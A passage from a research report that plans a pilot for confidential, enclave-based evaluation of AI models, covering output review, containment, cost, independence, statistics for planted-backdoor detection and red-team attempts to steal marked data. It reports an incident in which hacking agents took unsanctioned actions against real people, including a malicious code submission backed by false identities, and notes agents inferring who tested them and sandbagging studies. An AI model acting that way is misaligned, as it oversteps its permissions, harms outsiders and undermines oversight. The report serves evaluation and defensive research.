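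**Review of outputs.** Four models, four conditions (before any fine-tuning and after each of the three runs) and two question formats give 32 scores. The output reviewer checks that the file contains only these scores, at the agreed precision, and the hashes. In the 2024 rehearsal, the two organisations approved the release themselves. That worked for public material, but with real secrets the developer could delay a bad score by calling it confidential, and the evaluator could try to take out more information than the plan allows. The models can carry coded labels so that the reviewer doesn't know which scores belong to the developer.

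The reviewer is another person who could leak secrets, but they see only a page of numbers, never the weights or the questions. If a later test had to release written answers, reviewing them would be much harder and might require someone with a security clearance and knowledge of virology.

Each side gets a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to dispute the result. A developer might say that some questions were wrong, or that a bug had lowered the comparison models' scores. The enclave destroys its contents at shutdown, but the developer still has the weights and the evaluator still has the questions, so the referee can order a second run and use the hashes to check that both have supplied the same files as before. For an exact repeat, the plan also has to fix the random numbers used in training, and even then small differences between machines may change a score slightly. If the developer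 disputes the questions, the referee may have to read them or appoint a virologist to do so.

The published result should include the claim, the verdict, the hashes, the log and who filled each role. Naming the evaluator should be required because, as Brundage and colleagues note, some companies do not usually reveal which outside organisations they work with. The developer can ask the referee to remove a specific secret but cannot block the verdict, whereas OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's conclusions. If the test reveals a serious danger, the evaluator should tell the developer what the model can do within the agreed number of hours, without sharing the test questions.

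**Deletion.** The operator shuts down the enclave, wipes the disks and cancels all logins, and each party confirms in writing that it has kept only what the contract allows. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a stricter rule for its own design, under which confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even when encrypted. A pilot could adopt part of this rule by destroying its disks on the premises. This would cost little, and the developer would not have to worry about future attacks on the encryption.

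### Containing the tested model

A model that answers fixed questions and has no tools can do little except produce text. In the virology test, the most dangerous item in the facility would be the copy of the model that had relearned virology. The operator must keep this copy inside the enclave, and the software should score its answers and then delete them.

Agents, which can run programs and use websites, need much stronger containment. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes incidents that July in a hacking exercise on simulated networks, which the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and the other two came from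 a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 must have taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the most serious case, the agent made a malicious submission to a real software project and created false identities to press a maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm. The agents used the connection that AISI had given them, and none broke out of the protected environment.

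AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on July 25. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected traffic through an anonymity network. AISI had no system designed to watch the agents as they worked. It also admits that it misconfigured some task instructions, which made success within the intended limits appear impossible to some agents. Other agents exceeded those limits even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

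AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. In October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Most testing could then resume. These are AISI's own accounts, and it planned to have METR review the incident independently. They are still the most useful evidence available on containment, partly because AISI included so many details that were embarrassing to it.

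A pilot can avoid the main danger by having no internet connection beyond the encrypted channels that the parties use to send material and collect results. Equipment outside the enclave should block all other connections, so that the model cannot alter the block. Monitoring is harder because an enclave hides the model's activity from the operator, whereas AISI's staff could read the agents' records. The monitor therefore has to run inside the enclave, as part of the code that both sides approve. When the model breaks a rule, the monitor should stop the run and send the operator only the rule's number, since a fuller alert might quote a secret question.

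Each run should also start on a clean machine. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. Agents without internet access could use a shared folder in the same way.

An AI agent can work out who is testing it even on an isolated machine. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its protected environments had, despite precautions, identified the institute by name, inferred a staff member's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A pilot should therefore use neutral names for files and accounts, especially since a model that knows who is testing it may behave differently.

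### Size, staff and cost

A first pilot should involve one developer, one main claim and perhaps one or two additional checks that take little extra work. It should have a fixed number of machine hours, a closing date and no open internet access. A second developer would bring its own lawyers and confidential code, and would want protection from the first developer.

The pilot should test a model that is already on sale. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rarely get access more than a few weeks before a launch. That would leave little time for code review and give the developer a reason to cut it short. Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks to review several incidents involving Anthropic's models, which the two could extend by mutual agreement. Eight weeks would also be reasonable for the pilot's test, starting after the parties have signed the contract and prepared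 the site.

Eight H200 GPUs would be enough for the pilot. Based on earlier work on a model of similar size, the longest fine-tuning run would take about a day on two GPUs, so four pairs could handle the tested model and the three comparison models at once. A limit of 100 hours would leave time for the shorter runs and one or two repeats. At an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, using all eight GPUs for 100 hours would cost $4,000.

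The comparison models would cost far more. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations for a model with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens. A GPU that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second would need almost 16,000 hours, at a cost of about $79,000 at the same price. Three models would cost nearly $240,000. A developer that had kept a suitable model from its own research could save much of this, though the evaluator would need some proof of what that model had been trained on.

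No published trial includes a staff budget. The technical report on the Gemini trials has 30 authors from five organisations, half of them at Google, but it doesn't list how much time each person spent. AISI had more than 30 researchers on its technical team by May 2024, but for a much wider programme. The five roles above, plus an engineer and a lawyer for each side, come to an estimated nine people, most of them part-time, not counting the guards and the developer's own security reviewers.

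Figures for security review are even scarcer. The closest is from AISI, where several teams took about nine weeks after the July incident to complete a first phase of changes. A site without internet access would have fewer problems to solve, but it would be new and its staff would not have worked together before. A plan that allowed only a week for security would not be credible.

### Money and independence

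The Gemini trials show how easily the supposedly separate parts of a test can become connected. Google controlled the model, the cloud and the attestation service. OpenMined, whose software stood between the two sides, lists Google among its early funders, although its more recent work has had a multi-year commitment from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Andrew Trask, first author of the technical report, lists both Google and OpenMined as affiliations. There is no sign that these connections affected the result, and a first attempt probably needed people who already knew one another. But a sceptic would have good reason not to call the arrangement independent.

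The simplest arrangement would be for the developer to pay for everything, since it has the money and benefits from a credible result. The usual objection is that an evaluator will be lenient with a client. The developer could reduce this risk by paying the full fee in advance, so that the fee doesn't depend on the verdict. But an evaluator that hopes for a second contract will still hesitate to publish a harsh verdict.

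A grant from a foundation or government would weaken that incentive, but funders can have biases too. One that believes AI is very dangerous, for example, might prefer a test that the model fails. Fixing the claim and pass mark in advance reduces this pressure, though a funder could still influence which claim the evaluator chooses. It might be fairest for the developer to pay for its own staff and the comparison models, and for a grant to cover the evaluator, operator, output reviewer and referee.

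Public money doesn't guarantee access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot legally compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. Even an evaluator with a secure budget has to stay on good enough terms with the developer to get the next model. This dependence is arguably stronger than financial dependence, because a foundation can replace a lost fee but only the developer can supply the weights.

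Pilots should not wait until the law gives evaluators a right of access, because legislators would then have to write rules for a procedure that nobody had tried, and developers could argue that it was unworkable. A voluntary pilot can at least show how long code review takes and what people argue about. The parties should call it a trial of a method and avoid the word "oversight", because the developer can still withdraw. The contract can discourage withdrawal by requiring a public explanation.

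The pool of possible reviewers is also small. Both AISI and Anthropic asked METR to examine their incidents, and METR relies on developers for access to their models. If the output reviewer and referee came from the same few organisations, they would soon be judging people who had recently judged them. A pilot could recruit from outside these organisations, for example a retired judge to settle disputes or a national statistics office to check outputs. Statistics offices already decide which figures researchers can take away from confidential data, so their staff would need to learn about AI but would already know the basic task.

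## What would count as success or failure

The parties should write down their pass marks before a pilot begins, because afterwards either side could present almost any outcome as progress.

### Criteria from earlier work

Trask and colleagues assessed the 2024 rehearsal on perceived trust (how well the parties thought the system protected the model and the data), usability (how much time and staff the evaluation needed) and bureaucratic burden (how long each party took to gather its approvals). They set no pass mark for any of them. In their 2026 report on the Gemini trials, they wrote that success depends on whether organisations trust the system enough to give it their proprietary material. The Gemini trials met that standard before the model answered any prompts, because the organisations had already agreed to use the system with their material.

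Confidence matters because nobody can test a model if its developer doesn't trust the machine enough to load it. But people can trust a machine that leaks information, and none of these criteria tests whether the evaluation reached the right answer.

AVERI's *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They differ from Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, which grade access. The costs are rough estimates, and the last column gives the forecast from January 2026.

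| Level | Length | Can detect | Can miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to elicit; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | Problems in systems that nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
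| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques unknown to the auditors | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

A first pilot would provide AAL-1 assurance at best. It would use hardware attestation, which is part of AAL-4, but the evaluators would examine one model for a few weeks and learn almost nothing about the company. The levels describe what an audit of a given depth could catch. They do not include error rates, a test of whether the evaluator's questions stayed secret, or criteria for deciding that an audit has failed.

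### Five groups of criteria

No published trial has set pass marks for secure evaluation, so most of the thresholds below are illustrative.

| Group | Measure | Pass mark | Failure condition | Origin of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Verdicts on models with and without planted flaws | At most 1 miss in 22 flawed models and 1 false alarm in 46 clean ones | More errors, or different verdicts inside and outside the enclave | Illustrative targets of 80% detection and 10% false alarms; the counts follow from them |
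| Secrets | Marked data that a hired team extracts | None in four weeks, though the team finds a hole left open on purpose | Any marked data gets out | Illustrative |
| Integrity | Deliberate alterations that the checks catch | All of them | One goes unnoticed, or one side cannot check for itself | Illustrative |
| Time and cost | Weeks, staff hours and money | Eight weeks of testing; under $600,000 | The pilot exceeds either limit | Eight weeks is what Anthropic first gave METR for a review; $600,000 is the top of Brundage and colleagues' AAL-1 range |
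| Consequences | What follows the verdict | Publication within 30 days; the developer does what it promised in writing | Someone blocks the verdict, or no result could have changed a decision | Illustrative |

The parties should not average these into one score. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges trade-offs between scrutiny, security and efficiency, and a pilot could easily save time by skipping code review. A pilot that missed only the time and cost limits would still show that the method works, but few companies would want to repeat it.

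### How many planted flaws are enough

Finding nine of ten planted flaws would not establish that a method has a true detection rate of at least 80%. The exact 95% interval for that rate runs from about 55% to 99.7%, because luck matters a lot with ten models. A method that finds only 70% of flaws in the long run would find at least nine of ten with probability 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 15%.

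To establish it, the evaluator needs a result that a method with exactly 80% detection would produce less than 5% of the time. Such a method finds 14 flaws in a row with probability 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. For 13 in a row, the probability is 5.5%, so 14 is the minimum if the method misses none. (The interval above leaves only 2.5% at each end. By that stricter standard, the minimum is 17.)

Good methods often fail a test that allows no misses. The table gives three tests that would each establish a detection rate of at least 80%, and the chance that a method with a true detection rate of 95% would pass each one.

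| Planted flaws | Misses allowed | Chance that the 95% method passes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 49% |
| 22 | 1 | 70% |
| 30 | 2 | 81% |

These have to be separate flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigator 16 times on each model, which shows how reliably it finds a particular flaw but does not increase the number of flaws tested. The investigators also must not know which models have flaws. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate detection rates from their sandbagging game, partly because a team that has learned the answers cannot play again. They give little weight to methods that worked only after the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. Automated tests are easier to repeat, provided that nobody adjusts them after seeing the answers.

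Most of this work can happen before the pilot, on small open models and ordinary servers. Yang and Yeung's study of unlearning covered 820 models, so using a few dozen is realistic. The evaluator can then rerun perhaps three flawed and three clean models inside the enclave and check that the results match the earlier ones.

The evaluator also needs to test enough clean models to measure how often the method flags them by mistake. Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a flaw, and a method detects 80% of them but also flags 20% of clean models. It will flag 8 flawed models and 18 clean ones, so a flagged model has only a 31% chance of being flawed. If the method flags only 10% of clean models, the chance rises to 47%, which would justify a closer look but not a public accusation.

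Showing that a scanner's false-alarm rate is below 10% requires testing it on 29 clean models with no false alarms, or 46 with one. The Microsoft backdoor scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would get the same result about 5% of the time.

The clean models also have to be realistic. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams submitted backdoor detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen. The organisers trained 19,264 models, about half with backdoors. False alarms were a problem throughout, partly because clean models learn faulty shortcuts of their own, such as associating cows with grass, and these can look much like planted triggers.

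**Easy and hard flaws.** A detection rate applies only to the kind of flaw tested. In one TrojAI round on language models, where the triggers worked more than 95% of the time, four detectors ranked every flawed model above every clean one. When the organisers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In a round on question answering, the same change made little difference. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models with the easiest kind of training and 22.2% on those with the hardest, averaged across tools.

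Nobody knows which kind of planted flaw a naturally occurring flaw would resemble, so the evaluator should report a separate rate for each kind, even though splitting 22 models into groups makes each rate much less certain.

TrojAI's organisers also changed their main metric partway through. The original metric penalised confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities instead of improving detection. Eight weeks is too short to discover such a problem during the pilot, so the dry run should test the scoring rule too.

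### What 300 clean answers establish

If a model never breaks its rules in a test of 300 independent prompts, its violation rate on similar prompts is probably below 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no violations would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%.

The independence condition is hard to meet. If the 300 prompts are rewordings of 30 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 30 prompts, which would only show that the violation rate is below about 10%. The scorer also has to detect violations. If it misses half of them, 300 apparently clean answers only show that the rate is below 2%.

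One of the example claims allowed up to nine violations among 1,000 specific prompts. To support the broader claim that the violation rate on similar prompts is below 1%, a developer's model could have at most four violations in 1,000.

### Trying to steal marked data

To test security, Brundage and colleagues want AAL-4 audits to include attacks on the verification system itself. They also suggest adding "canary" data to test sets so that evaluators can check whether a model was trained on those sets.

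A pilot could combine these before anyone brings in real secrets. The developer loads a worthless model with random strings hidden among its weights, and the evaluator loads harmless questions containing other random strings. Each disk, connection and file gets its own string, so a recovered string shows which route the data took. A string of 128 random bits is practically impossible to guess, so recovering even one proves a leak.

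A hired team that works for neither party then has four weeks to recover as many strings as it can, with a bonus for each. Some members play a dishonest evaluator, who can use the approved operations and read the approved outputs. Others play a dishonest developer, and the rest play a dishonest host with physical access to the machine. The team should also look for secrets that cannot be marked with a string, such as the model's width.

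The organisers leave one security hole open without telling the team, such as an output check that lets through extra decimal places. If the team misses it, its failure to find other holes is very weak evidence that there are none.

If the team finds the deliberate hole and no other, that is still weak evidence that the facility is secure. The calculation for 300 prompts doesn't apply here, because it relies on the prompts being a sample of the questions people might ask, and the team's attacks are not a sample in this sense. An attacker needs only one attack that works, and can search for longer than four weeks with a bigger budget. Researchers have also repeatedly broken enclaves that people already relied on. The published result should therefore state how many people tried, for how long and with what access, and should not describe the facility as secure.

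Repeated scoring can reveal information about a secret test without an attack. TrojAI teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours and see its score, which let them adapt to the hidden models by trial and error. NIST held back another set of models to measure how much the teams had adapted. A developer that received a new score after each change to its model could adapt to secret questions in the same way, so the contract should limit how often anyone can reuse the questions.

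### Checking the run, the cost and the consequences

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a model's name does not prove which model someone tested, since a host could substitute a modified one. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), commercial evaluation services from Amazon, OpenAI and Google did not sign their results cryptographically, so readers had to trust whoever reported them. A pilot can improve on this, and its checks can be tested before the real run. An outsider changes one weight, one question and one line of scoring code, presents an old attestation report, and deletes a log entry, and the checks should catch all five.

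*AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that there is no common standard for verifying different makers' enclaves, so the parties also have to agree on which attestation reports they will accept.

Even when the hash is correct, a faulty prompt template or a bug in the software that runs the model can lower its scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* document, which government institutes from nine countries and the EU published in July 2026, warns of both faults and recommends comparing early results with published ones. In a pilot, the evaluator could run a public test inside the enclave and investigate any large difference from the developer's own score.

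The comparison models and GPU time would together cost roughly $245,000 on the earlier estimates, leaving about $355,000 for staff, the site and the hired team. The parties should record staff hours on both sides, because Charnock and colleagues warn that deeper access can strain a developer's staff. They should also record how long each party takes to gather approvals.

Criteria about consequences are the hardest to test, because when a model passes, no one learns whether the developer would have accepted a bad result. Advance commitments help. The institutes' guidance describes preregistration as approving both the experiments and draft reports of the results before anyone sets up the model. In a pilot, the developer's lawyers could approve two draft reports, one for each verdict. The developer would also state what it will do if the claim fails, such as withdraw it or restrict the model's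 answers about virology. If the developer cannot name any decision that the result might change, the parties should choose another claim.

### What the report must disclose

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guidance for outside evaluators who run automated tests. Applied to a pilot, it would require the published report to state:

- why the evaluator ran the test, exactly what it measures, and what it leaves out
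- the model version, who hosted it, the version of the evaluation code, and the settings and prompt templates
- whether the safeguards were on, and any attempts to bypass them
- how the evaluator adjusted the prompts, and whether the final questions were separate from those used for the adjustments
- how often an automatic scorer agreed with human judges
- the uncertainty of each score
- any remarks by the model about being tested, with the caveat that silence does not rule out awareness

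The report should also include what Brundage and colleagues ask of an audit report, including the level of assurance, the auditor's reservations and the reasons for any exclusions. They also want findings to expire when the conditions behind them change, so a result tied to one hash should expire when the developer releases a new version.

The guidance to keep full logs and read transcripts, particularly of failed or odd runs, conflicts with the secrecy of the virology test, in which the software scores the answers and deletes them. The evaluator could keep and read every transcript from the dry run, which uses harmless questions, and say in the report that nobody read those from the real test. Reading the dry-run transcripts would catch formatting errors but might miss a fault that only the secret questions trigger.

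The guidance also covers only existing tests of what models can do. It leaves out safeguard testing, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results, so a pilot with newly written secret questions and a violation-rate test would need its own rules for all three.

### When to stop

The pilot should stop before any real secrets arrive if the hired team finds a leak that nobody can close, or if the test cannot tell flawed models from clean ones. During the run, it should stop if an attestation report does not match, a machine opens an unexpected connection, or the output file contains anything not on the agreed list. If researchers announce a new attack on the hardware, the parties should pause until the host can show that the site is protected against it.

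Nobody should stop or restart a run because of its scores. Suppose a model's true violation rate is 1%, and the developer may try again with 300 new prompts whenever a violation appears. Each attempt has a 4.9% chance of producing no violations, so a developer who can make five attempts has a 22% chance of getting at least one clean run. The evaluation report must therefore list every attempt, including abandoned ones.

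A pilot that stops under these rules has failed or remains inconclusive, but one that refutes the developer's claim has succeeded if it meets the five groups of criteria. If the model gets an excellent score after a failed attestation check, the pilot has failed, because nobody knows which model produced the score. The report should give separate verdicts on the facility and the model. Otherwise, a headline about a "failed audit" could mean either that the evaluators found a problem with the model or that their equipment broke down, and developers would have another reason to avoid taking part.

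### Objections to relying on a pass

Keeping test questions secret makes bad ones harder to spot. The evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing a second set written to the same specification, having an outside virologist review the secret set, and releasing harmless questions once they are no longer in use. If a model does much better on the public set than on the secret one, it may have trained on the public set. Even with these measures, the evaluator would need evidence that the questions measure something relevant to weapons, as it would for a public test.

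Developers who volunteer are probably not typical. A company that expects a bad result can decline, and a willing one may review code faster and argue less. A successful pilot is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the industry, and the process may take longer with a reluctant developer. Organisers could publish how many developers they asked and how many refused, though some developers might not take part on those terms. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds information without good reason, but an auditor can hardly apply that rule to a company that never agreed to an audit.

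The model's small size matters more for some criteria than for others. Contracts, publication rules and dispute handling should work much the same for a large model, but detection rates may not hold. TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion weights, and Reese and colleagues report that methods based on statistics of the weights worked less well as models grew. The security result may not hold either, because a model spread across many machines has more connections to protect. Before relying on the method for a leading model, researchers should repeat the planted-flaw tests at several sizes to see whether detection falls.

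A developer might also present a pass as proof that its model is safe. The contract can require any advertisement that mentions the pilot to quote an agreed statement in full, such as "On this date, the model with this hash met the agreed limit on these virology tests. The result does not cover later versions, other dangers or the company's security." The contract can also let the evaluator publicly correct misleading claims. Journalists and customers may still shorten the statement to "passed", because the contract does not bind them. If a developer will not agree to such a statement, the evaluator should not run the test.
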